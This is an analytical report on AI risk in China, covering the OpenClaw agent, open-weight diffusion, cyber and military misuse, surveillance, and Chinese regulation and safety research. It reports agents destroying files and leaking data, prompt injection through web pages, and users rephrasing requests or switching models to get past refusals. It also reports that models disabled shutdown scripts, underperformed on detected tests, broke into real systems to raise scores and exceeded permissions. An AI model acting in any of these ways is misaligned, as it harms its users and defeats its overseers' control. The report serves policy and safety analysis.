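Token use is harder to inflate with nominal projects. China's National Data Administration counted 100 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025 and 140 trillion in March 2026. But token counts measure how much work models do, not how useful it is, so they treat tokens from an agent that runs all night to no purpose the same as tokens from one that finishes a job.

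### The OpenClaw craze

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can control a user's computer to do things like manage social media accounts or watch share prices. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created it, and in early 2026 it became a craze in China, where people nicknamed it "the lobster". Dozens of companies released their own versions within weeks, and retirees queued at pop-up events to get it installed.

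OpenClaw needs broad access to the user's computer, and users extend it with plugins called skills. The security firm Snyk found critical problems, such as malware, in 13% of the skills on two popular sites. A consultant in Shanghai told The Wire China that when he asked Tencent's version to sort his files into two folders, it permanently erased dozens of documents, including reports for clients. Other users said their agents had shared company finances with strangers or run up large bills in the background.

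Nobody knows how common such accidents were. The OECD's *AI Agent 'OpenClaw' Causes Academic Fraud and Financial Loss* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, classes some of the Chinese coverage of OpenClaw as describing only a hazard that could lead to harm, rather than harm that has happened.

Official warnings came quickly. The newsletter AI Safety in China dates the first to 5 February, when the industry ministry's vulnerability database flagged "relatively high security risks" in some versions of the agent. In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team described how hidden instructions in a web page could make the agent leak data. About a week later the Ministry of State Security published a "safe lobster farming manual", and the topic drew more than a million views on one social platform. China's main standards body then drafted a guide covering everything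 from installation to removal.

According to The Wire China, regulators also banned employees of government agencies and state-owned companies from using OpenClaw. Futurism, citing Reuters, reports instead that the agencies and companies themselves warned staff not to install it.

Other parts of the state were encouraging agents at the same time. Premier Li Qiang's annual work report mentioned them for the first time in March, according to Shiv Nadar University's *Raising a Lobster*. International Intrigue's *Why China is raising lobsters* counts at least four municipalities that offered subsidies to companies building on OpenClaw. The episode suggests that Chinese authorities can respond within weeks to harm that is visible and easy to trace to one program, even one that fits their industrial policy. It is weak evidence of how they would handle a danger that built up unnoticed.

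A widely used model can cause many accidents even if it is well behind the frontier. If an agent makes a damaging mistake once in 100,000 tasks, and 100 million people each give it one task a day, it will make 1,000 damaging mistakes a day. A new version with half the error rate would still cause more accidents if use tripled.

Most of these accidents would be small and separate. A catastrophe is more likely if many systems fail together. If 1,000 companies use AI agents that each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year, and the failures are independent, about ten companies will have one each year and the rest can take over their work. If all 1,000 companies depend on the same plugin, and it has a 1% chance of failing everywhere in any year, the average is still ten failures a year, but all the companies fail at once in about one year out of 100, on average.

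How bad that year would be depends on what the agents control. CCTV News reports that AI has reached China's steel, power and telecoms industries, with uses such as product development, quality inspection and customer service. A faulty agent that operated part of the grid might black out a city, which a customer service agent can't do. Safeguards on agents are still weak. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT, the state-affiliated testing body, examined agents on personal devices in early 2026 and found that many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

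### How far Chinese models have spread abroad

Chinese models took the top six places in a global ranking of AI use, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026). The ranking counts calls, the requests software sends to a model. CCTV News doesn't name the ranking, but if the ranking covers a marketplace such as OpenRouter, it leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly and companies that run a downloaded model on their own machines. Counting calls also favours cheap models, since developers can afford to send them more requests.

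Download counts don't show how many people use a model, because a cloud company may download it once and serve it to a million people, and an automated test may download the same file every night. CAISI found that DeepSeek downloads rose by nearly 1,000% during 2025, which shows fast-growing interest but can't be converted into a number of users.

Revenue shows the same pattern as the other two measures. Graylin, who attended the Shanghai conference in July 2026, found that Chinese customers pay little for text models and that demand from abroad has become the companies' main source of growth. This gives them a commercial reason to keep publishing weights, because free downloads advertise their paid services. Heads of Chinese labs told Graylin that the government wasn't pressing them to close their models, but they were speaking at a conference that Xi Jinping had opened, so they had little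 reason to complain about the government.

It is easier to document what China has offered developing countries than how much they use Chinese AI. In its AI Plus policy, China promises to help them build their AI capabilities, and Xi announced 5,000 training places for their citizens over five years, which is only 1,000 a year for much of the world's population. Free model weights may do more to spread Chinese AI, since a university or ministry can adapt a small model without paying a foreign company for every request. The largest models are less suitable because they need a data centre.

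Once an open-weight model has spread, its developer can't recall it. If researchers later find a serious flaw, the developer can release a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Users can also alter a model and pass it on under another name, so even a government trying to find every copy wouldn't know what to look for.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a consultant who used Claude to design a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic stopped the design work by banning the consultant's account, but the ban did not affect the finished platform, which the service was already running on its own computers with a local model. An open-weight developer cannot cut off any user by banning an account, because anyone can run the model on their own computers from the day it is released.

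Graylin cites July reports by Reuters and the *Financial Times* that Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models. Such limits could slow the supply of new models but would not affect the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people abroad already have.

### Cyberattacks and other misuse

The best-known misuse of AI by Chinese attackers involved an American model. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its programming agent. Fortune (2025) reported in November that the company had attributed the activity with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had tried to break into about 30 organisations. According to *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025), the attackers targeted government agencies, technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers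 but breached only a small number of them.

People chose the targets and supervised. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (DSC, 2025), a technology blog post, quotes Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, including moving through networks, collecting passwords and extracting data. If human labour had been the only limit, the same staff could have run five to ten times as many operations as before. The small number of breaches suggests that other things limit attackers too.

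Outsiders can't check the attribution, because Anthropic holds the records and attackers often imitate one another. In a later report, from September 2026, the company attributed one operation to a contractor for Chinese state security with only "low confidence".

By then, Anthropic wrote, the method had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated", from state services to lone individuals. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations and used agents that automatically rewrote its malware whenever security software detected it. Criminals used Claude to steal customer data and demand payment. CyberScoop (2026) also mentions Chinese undergraduates who ran an "exploit foundry", turning software flaws into working attacks. Chinese attackers were early users of the method, but a year later they were only some of its users.

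Anthropic points out that anyone can download frameworks, such as PentAGI, that automate each step of an attack, so attackers don't need to build their own. It expects more individuals and organised groups to adopt them. An attacker could combine one of these frameworks with a cheap open-weight model or with stolen access to a closed model. In one case, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

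Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, so attackers who want an open model will probably often choose a Chinese one. This is an inference from supply and is not evidence of the attackers' nationality. Anthropic can close the account of a Chinese spy who uses Claude, but no company can take away a Chinese model that a European criminal has downloaded. K3.1 Pro refused none of the attack tasks in the British tests described earlier, so a criminal using it would probably not need to disable its safeguards.

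Published cases give a skewed picture of which models people misuse. Anthropic can study Claude's misuse because every request passes through its servers. When people run a downloaded model on their own hardware, its developer doesn't see their requests, and investigators usually see only the damage. The large number of documented cases involving American models therefore does not show that people misuse Chinese models less.

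Weak safeguards on one model can also undermine strong ones on another. Anthropic describes a reseller that gave virologists access to Claude from a region where the company doesn't offer it. The virologists had a state grant for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus, which means research that gives the virus new abilities. The reseller began sending requests that Claude refused to models with more permissive safeguards. Anthropic's summary doesn't name the country or the other models, and it presents the case as one that could support weapons development, not as a weapons programme.

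### What the Chinese military wants from AI

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish many of their requests to suppliers. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined thousands of these requests from 2023 and 2024.

They found requests for AI in every domain of warfare. Many are for decision support, in which software gathers information and suggests options, and a person decides. According to CSET, some of these systems would use public data to inform strategic decisions, and others would help officers choose targets. The PLA also wants software that combines data from many sensors, partly to make decisions faster. Chinese leaders distrust their own chain of command and fear that a fast-moving war would overwhelm it, so software that anticipates an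 enemy's moves appeals to them.

Later requests mention specific models. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes one in which a military buyer wanted a system built on DeepSeek to command a group of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province sought a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks and defence.

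A request shows that someone in the PLA wanted a system, but the supplier may fail to build it, or the PLA may buy it and leave it in storage. Public requests probably omit the most secret work, including anything connected to nuclear weapons. They could therefore overstate what the PLA has in ordinary areas and understate what it has in the most dangerous ones. CSET recommends continued monitoring to catch "early signs of operational deployment".

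Other evidence confirms that some of the hardware exists. China's military parade in September 2025 featured aerial and underwater drones, unmanned ground vehicles and autonomous combat aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The PLA is also testing AI to track ships and find targets. But a parade can't show how well a drone works when an enemy jams its signals, and the PLA doesn't publish frank assessments of its exercises.

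Anthropic's records are more detailed because they show people at work. The company found three China-based users doing military research with Claude. One wrote a technical proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes and had Claude criticise each draft as a hostile reviewer. Another collected information on foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers.

The third user built about 16 software modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defences. The software ranked an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability. Midway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early-warning radar and Patriot missile batteries. Anthropic linked this user to Chinese research institutions including the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. The work shows that at least one researcher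 with apparent military ties was using AI to plan the opening of an attack on Taiwan, though it was a simulation, and armed forces routinely simulate wars they may never fight.

All three chose an American model, although Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and better performance may be the reason. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), simulated drones guided by Claude Opus 5's code hit a parked vehicle in 80% of launches, compared with 15% for those guided by Kimi K3's code. The radar researcher also ran a second model on an internal network, where Anthropic couldn't observe it.

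### From a Taiwan crisis to nuclear war

A war over Taiwan is the clearest way military AI could contribute to a global catastrophe without any system escaping human control. Such a war could become nuclear even without AI, so AI accounts for only the risk it adds at each step.

Suppose China holds large exercises around Taiwan, the US sends ships, and each side watches for signs that the other is about to attack. A Chinese decision-support system combines radar, satellite images and public data, and produces a warning that an American strike is likely. CSET's findings are good evidence that the PLA wants systems of this kind. There is no public case of such a system giving a wrong assessment of an opponent in a crisis, but errors are likely because developers have no data from a modern war between the US and China, which last fought each other in the Korean War.

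Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it detects 99% of real attack preparations and raises a false alarm on 1% of other days. Only about 9% of its alarms are real if the enemy prepares an attack on one day in 1,000, but about 84% are real if the enemy does so on one day in 20. The chance that an alarm is real therefore depends on how likely an attack was beforehand, which the two governments would be unsure about in a crisis.

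The commanders must then decide how long to check the alarm. If it is real and they wait, they could lose the radars, command posts and missiles that an enemy would hit first. The faster they think the enemy can act, the less time they will allow. The PLA's requests show that it values speed, and in the Taiwan scenario, a researcher works out which radars and air defences to suppress first. However, faster analysis could also leave people more time to think, and better sensors could expose a false alarm. Which effect would be stronger depends on how commanders use the time they save, and there is very little evidence about that.

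If one side does strike, the fighting could spread to nuclear forces by accident. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so if American forces attacked DF-26 launchers to protect their ships, Beijing might mistake this for the start of an attack on its nuclear weapons. An AI system could make the mistake worse by classifying the strikes as part of a pattern. The missile's two roles are well documented, but we can only guess how Chinese leaders would interpret such an attack.

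The last step is a decision to use nuclear weapons. China has pledged never to use them first, though a government that believed it was already under nuclear attack might not consider its own launch first use. US defence officials think China is developing the ability to launch on warning, before enemy missiles land, which would leave only minutes to check whether an alarm was real.

Past crises are somewhat reassuring. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. China and the Soviet Union fought on their border in 1969, but neither used its nuclear weapons. However, there are few such cases, and Petrov doubted a system he knew was new and unreliable. An officer might be more likely to trust software that had been right for years.

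China and the US have affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This rules out a machine that launches by itself, but it wouldn't prevent the sequence described here, in which people make every decision while relying on a mistaken analysis.

### Surveillance, censorship and entrenched rule

China's security services provide some of the best evidence on whether AI could help a small group rule permanently. Most of this evidence comes from four operations that Anthropic stopped in the first seven months of 2026.

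| Targets | What the operators did with Claude | Who Anthropic thinks they were |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghurs in Syria | Profiled people from over 100 WhatsApp groups and wrote messages in Arabic to recruit informants | A contractor for state security (low confidence) |
| Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | Compiled files on scandals and other possible leverage | A government-aligned intelligence operation |
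| Petitioners, activists and overseas dissidents | Wrote daily briefings and named ten private citizens for "control" | City police, a police academy student and a local state security bureau |
| Dissidents, minorities and foreign media | Scored 15 to 30 or more news articles a day for political sensitivity | A contractor for government clients (medium confidence) |

"Control" could mean intercepting people before they file a complaint, summoning them for questioning, or monitoring their movements and messages. The local security bureau also turned its methods into a manual, which suggests it expected other staff to adopt them.

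Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI was making surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026). That efficiency could still matter a great deal, because an analyst who once needed two working days to write a file on someone, and now needs 20 minutes to check one, can cover 48 times as many people. Security services that once had to concentrate on known activists could then watch their acquaintances too.

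According to Anthropic, the religious affairs unit shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. This is the most direct evidence that AI can replace the people a repressive government depends on. With fewer analysts, there are fewer people who might refuse an order or warn a target. But in its fuller account, Anthropic describes one operator doing a team's work and gives no earlier staff numbers, so the size of the change is hard to judge.

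These cases also concern people who read and write reports, but a government that wanted to rule without public consent would still need police to make arrests and soldiers to put down an uprising. Replacing them would take far more capable robots than China has. The Communist Party has held power since 1949, nearly all that time without modern AI, so its survival can't show what AI contributes.

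Such uses are likely to grow under the AI Plus policy, which calls for AI in "public security early warning" and for "precise identification of information" online. They also occur outside China, as the platform in Mali shows, and Iranian security units used Claude to build tools for identifying critics. These uses don't require frontier models. All of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's less advanced models, so a longer American lead would do little to prevent them.

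AI also gives the Chinese government a new way to control what people read. Graylin found that Chinese regulators understand AI safety mainly as controlling information, including whether a model's answers follow state rules on political content. Search engines let people compare several sources, whereas a chatbot usually gives one answer. China has more than 700 million AI users, so a rule about a few popular models can influence what half the country reads. How much this changes people's beliefs is unknown. Open weights partly weaken this control, because users abroad can retrain a Chinese model to discuss subjects its developer had to suppress.

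A model can also refuse to help with repression, as a human analyst might. Claude declined to write one weekly report on suppressing unrest, but when the user rephrased the request, it produced the guidance that named the ten citizens. In another case it complied over many sessions. Klein said that some operators moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards became too much trouble. A security service that runs its own copy of a model can train it not to refuse, and no outside company will see how the service uses it.

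## What Chinese laws, officials, scientists and citizens say about the risks

China's binding AI rules mostly govern the content that models produce for the public. Weapons and loss of control over AI come up mainly in guidance, speeches and expert reports, which companies can ignore with much milder consequences. These non-binding documents have become far more specific about catastrophe since 2024, but the binding rules have changed less in this respect.

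### Binding rules

The main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, issued in 2023 by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's leading AI regulator. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that a provider whose model could sway public opinion or mobilise people must register it and pass a security assessment before release. The provider has to show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects people's rights and is reasonably transparent and reliable. None of these criteria covers whether the model could help someone make a weapon or would resist being shut down.

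The measures apply to services for the public, so they don't cover a powerful model that a company uses only internally. That gap matters because loss of control could begin inside a company before it releases the model.

A more detailed national standard took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 risks and calls for developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, notes that violations of core socialist values, such as "undermining national unity", come first on the list. One set of sample questions treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. The standard is formally a recommendation, but according to China Media Project, no company can legally launch a public model without filing it with the CAC and meeting the regulator's standards.

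In October 2025 China amended its Cybersecurity Law to mention AI for the first time. The new Article 20 requires the state to encourage AI innovation, but also to tighten ethical oversight, guard against risks and supervise security more closely. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, notes that the article creates no detailed duties for companies but gives regulators a legal basis for later rules.

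*China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes an opinion in which the Supreme People's Court makes providers of AI software liable only if they were at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care the more autonomous a system is. The court applies a harsher standard to robots. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but it is a weaker deterrent against catastrophes because no company could pay for the damage.

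By late October 2026 the government also had new export controls on AI. Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that it did not expect them to end open-weight releases.

China has no general AI law. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, and the national legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared. Several groups of scholars have written their own drafts. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one of these groups, wants the State Council to have explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of AI that could threaten human survival. AI Safety in China reports that he also wants strict criteria to prevent abuse of this power, and that he admits Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive law now. The government could probably stop a company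 without such a law, but writing the power into law would establish in advance who makes the decision and what evidence they need.

### Plans, standards and guidance

Chinese government plans show the state's priorities more than they impose duties. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes how the 2017 AI plan mobilised ministries, local governments and private companies, with the Ministry of Science and Technology in charge and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) "playing only a marginal role". By 2023 the CAC was issuing the main AI regulation. This shift of some authority from a ministry that promotes research to an agency that polices information helps explain why the binding rules focus on content.

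The Communist Party's October 2025 proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for using AI throughout the economy and improving the laws and ethical rules that govern it. They also list AI, biology and nuclear matters among the fields in which China should strengthen its national security.

In February 2025 a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks, though the listing is weak evidence of preparation. More detailed guidelines issued in September sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They also advise providers to monitor their models' inputs and outputs, which isn't possible for downloaded copies.

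The AI Safety Governance Framework goes furthest on catastrophic risk. Its main author, TC260, is a national standards committee guided by the CAC and has published a new version every September since 2024. The 2025 version, Framework 2.0, covered the spread of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. In an official commentary, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the change a "major leap", China Daily reports.

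In Framework 2.0, TC260 recognised that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but it proposed only to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread from open models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) called this response unsatisfying but welcomed the admission of the problem.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more concrete. It describes models that may obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. A box describes reported cases in which models altered or disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse when they detected a test, and broke into real external systems to improve their scores. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people should watch whether its pace and direction will exceed human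 control.

TC260 criticizes closed models because outsiders can't inspect their rules, and open models because users can remove their safeguards and nobody can repair copies of them. The committee treats the spread of open weights as a source of risk, although China's leaders promote this approach. It still calls innovation the "first priority", and it lists foreign export controls among supply-chain dangers.

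The law professor Wen Yuheng said on state television that companies don't have to follow the framework, but that regulators would use it as a yardstick for judging them (transcribed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which covers the 2025 version, argues that the CAC has avoided rushing into new binding rules and keeps its influence through yearly updates to the framework. Unlike legislation, guidance can keep up with fast-moving technology, but a company that falls short of it faces no set penalty.

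| Text | Force | Loss of control | Weapons and attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Binding | No specific requirement | No specific requirement |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (2025) | Binding on the state, no detailed duties for companies | Only as "risk prevention" in general | Only as "risk prevention" in general |
| Emergency response guidelines (2025) | Guidance | Not a main concern | AI-generated cyberattacks |
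| Framework 2.0 (2025) | Guidance | A governing principle | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons |
| Framework 3.0 (2026) | Guidance | A governing principle, with reported cases | Includes cyberattacks that AI agents start themselves |

China's first national standards on AI security also covered only current harms, AI Safety in China found in 2025. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a later 90-page TC260 report that identifies 11 threats from agents. Most are everyday problems such as data leaks, but the report also proposes limits on how autonomously agents may act and ways for people to intervene. A state-led benchmark, begun in July 2026, again addresses current concerns such as data leaks and false answers, according to Chen (2026) in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.

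### Speeches by China's leaders

Speeches have no legal force in China, but officials look to them for direction. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and China's top science official, compared safety to a car's brakes, without which a driver can't safely accelerate on a highway. He called uncontrolled competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a likely but neglected threat, and promised that China would not join it, according to AI Safety in China. That April, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China needed systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* reports that in July Premier Li Qiang said humanity should always control AI.

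Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference for the first time in July 2026. China Daily's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026) lists the questions he said humanity must answer, such as how people can get along with thinking machines and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. Two months later, TC260 wrote that it had prepared Framework 3.0 partly to answer these questions, though it had probably begun this yearly update before Xi spoke.

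The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) quotes Xi urging the audience in the same speech to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". He spoke the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, when he had an obvious occasion to voice any fear of what people might do with open weights. His support for open source at that moment suggests that he considered the danger manageable, at least for models of that strength.

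Observers at the conference disagreed about how much had changed. Paul Triolo, who contributed to Graylin and colleagues, thought Xi's remarks on safety were groundbreaking, and heard a leading safety researcher joke that they "could have been written by me". Graylin thought regulators still equated safety with information control. He found loss of control largely absent from companies' priorities and expected proposals based on that risk to fail with Beijing. They differed partly because Triolo concentrated on institutes that specialise in safety, where Graylin also saw growing interest in loss of control.

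### Who works on frontier safety

China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists who began worrying about AI in the late 2010s. Invitations to foreign meetings, especially the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, made their concern more respectable at home. After Britain and the US founded safety institutes, the group set up a body that could talk to them and fit into Chinese politics.

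The association is a coalition whose address is at Tsinghua University. Its members include the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of AI and CAICT, the research body under the industry ministry. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represented China abroad and showed few signs of testing models or governing AI at home, although several members run tests. They think the government backed it chiefly to gain a place in international discussions. Its existence therefore shows that worried scientists have access to officials, but is weaker evidence that the officials share their worries.

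The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) focuses on the most extreme dangers. Its head, Zeng Yi, has pushed Chinese research towards catastrophic and existential risks. In tests using the institute's ForesightSafety Bench, some models exceeded their permissions or ignored an order to stop. In Triolo's view, Shanghai builds the testing infrastructure while Beijing works out which risks to test for. Concordia AI brings Chinese and foreign experts together. AI Safety in China reports that Xue Lan and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio took part in Concordia AI's safety forum at the 2026 World AI Conference.

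None of these organisations clearly has the power to stop a release. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory could demand early access to a company's model, and the laboratory also develops models that compete with those it might judge. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that in both countries, the people with the knowledge and capacity to test frontier models are not the ones with authority. In China, this means the CAC could block a model but would need others to tell it whether the model was dangerous.

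### Two official-leaning rankings of the risks

CAICT published a 58-page report on AI safety in November 2025 that ranked loss of control as a "medium-low priority" risk. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT ranks risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. Data leaks by chatbots in some industries rank as medium priority because they are common and the technology is mature, though the harm is fairly small. Loss of control scores very high on severity but low on near-term likelihood and maturity. CAICT still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation for it.

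A low probability doesn't by itself justify a low rank. Suppose leaks happen 100 times a year and cost 10 million yuan each, for an expected annual loss of 1 billion yuan. A disaster that would cost 100 trillion yuan and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in a given year has an expected annual loss of 100 billion yuan, a hundred times as much. These figures are illustrative, but they show that CAICT's ranking depends on giving likelihood and maturity a lot of weight relative to severity. Maturity is a doubtful reason to wait, since precautions against a new technology may take years to develop.

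CAICT's testing has also narrowed. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, covered topics such as a model's "appeal for power", but the update for early 2025 reported only on false answers, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Yet the 2025 report, written partly by people from the industry and public security ministries, followed foreign research closely and listed failures of "value alignment" among unknown risks. It seems to reflect an awareness of the frontier dangers and a decision to deal with them later.

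A second assessment came from the World Internet Conference, an annual event that the CAC organises. In its 2025 report, an expert committee warned of risks to "even human survival" and proposed emergency procedures for suspending dangerous experiments and halting deployment. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, divides the risks into five classes:

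- misuse and crime
- damage to reliable information
- failures of critical systems
- gradual harm to society, for example through jobs and education
- catastrophic and existential risks

The committee finds that the first three already cause the most harm, and it considers the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe poorly understood. It still ranks risk situations by urgency and potential consequences. For those that are urgent and hard to reverse, it wants tests before deployment, thresholds set in advance and a way for people to take over or shut the system down. It says advances towards superintelligence need particular care because nobody has rigorous scientific guarantees that people could control it. It wants research, deployment and use to proceed cautiously until such systems are adequately safe and controllable.

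This is much more cautious than CAICT's position. One reason may be that models from several companies broke into real systems in the year between the two reports. Another is that Zeng Yi, who led the 2026 report with Qiao Qian of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, specialises in extreme risks, as does Ó hÉigeartaigh. People from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and CAICT itself also contributed. The report states that it represents no country's position, and it leaves out military AI. The CAC was willing to host such views, which shows that they are acceptable in official circles. After the 2025 conference, though, official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI.

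### What Chinese developers have promised

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published commitment to test its models for dangerous capabilities and to act when one crosses a set threshold. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed nonprofit, wrote the fullest Chinese example with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework calls for developers to predict a model's abilities before training, test its safety before release and monitor it afterwards. It says they should add protection and oversight when a model approaches one of its "yellow lines". Its "red lines" include making harmful biological agents easier to obtain. The laboratory offered the framework as an example for companies, which don't have to follow it.

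In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed commitments under a state-backed industry alliance to assess safety before release, keep testing afterwards and fix weaknesses promptly. A revised version in July 2025 added a promise to examine possible abuse in "frontier fields" and had five new signatories. Neither version defines a dangerous capability or requires a company to withhold a model that has one. Thirteen companies have also signed commitments on the safety of agents, according to AI Safety in China.

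At the 2024 Seoul AI summit, some Chinese companies joined developers from other countries in promising to publish frontier safety policies. None of the Chinese signatories had done so by the second half of 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which also found patchy compliance elsewhere. The article noted that DeepSeek was missing from the revised Chinese commitments. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills, but it did not publish the results.

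Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make frontier safety policies compulsory, as California already does for large developers. They argue that regulators could mostly build on existing rules, which already require registration and tests before release. Regulators would have to add tests for dangerous capabilities and extend the rules to models that companies use internally.

Companies may still resist. Graylin found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance and already resent the existing rules. Several people at the labs told him that a chip shortage left less computing power for safety tests, which is plausible but also suits companies that want the US to drop its export controls. There are signs that companies are taking safety more seriously. In October 2026, AI Safety in China reported that ByteDance had a new safety department. Thorbecke (2026) argues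 in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern.

### Scientists and the public

Chinese scientists have joined Western colleagues in some of the starkest warnings about AI. Several prominent figures signed the 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign experts, have produced more detailed texts. In Beijing in 2024, participants proposed red lines against five things:

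- unauthorised self-replication
- seeking power
- deception
- serious cyberattacks
- help with making weapons

Later that year, Yao, Xue and Zhang Hongjiang, a founder of the Beijing Academy of AI, signed a statement asking governments to prepare for AI emergencies. The meeting in London in April 2026 warned that AI's growing skill at tasks such as designing pathogens was reducing the expertise an attacker would need.

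The signatories are eminent and some advise the government, but they chose to attend, so their agreement doesn't show what a typical Chinese AI researcher thinks. Publication counts cover more people. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier safety over the previous six months, many of them by 11 research groups. Topics included biological and chemical misuse, tests for power-seeking, and ways to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. The count showed a real but concentrated research community. It is now too old to indicate the field's size, and it doesn't measure whether developers use the results.

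Ordinary people in China are much more positive about AI than Americans are. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, compared with 39% in the United States. The roughly 1,000 people Ipsos interviewed online in China were more urban, educated and prosperous than the population as a whole. The statement was about everyday products, so a person could agree with it and still fear a catastrophe. The poll came before most people in China had used generative AI, and well before the troubles with OpenClaw.

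### Whether China is racing to general AI

Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, argues that China's strategy puts long-term development first, while Silicon Valley pursues superintelligence. The AI Plus policy supports this view, since it sets targets for using AI in the economy, not for reaching general intelligence. Brian Tse of Concordia AI said on *Chinese AI*, a podcast from The Cognitive Revolution, that Chinese developers think less than American ones about when AGI will arrive or about self-improving AI, and more about practical uses. Kristy Loke, another contributor to Graylin and colleagues, adds that a government that encourages companies to share their methods can't believe that a lead of a few months will decide everything.

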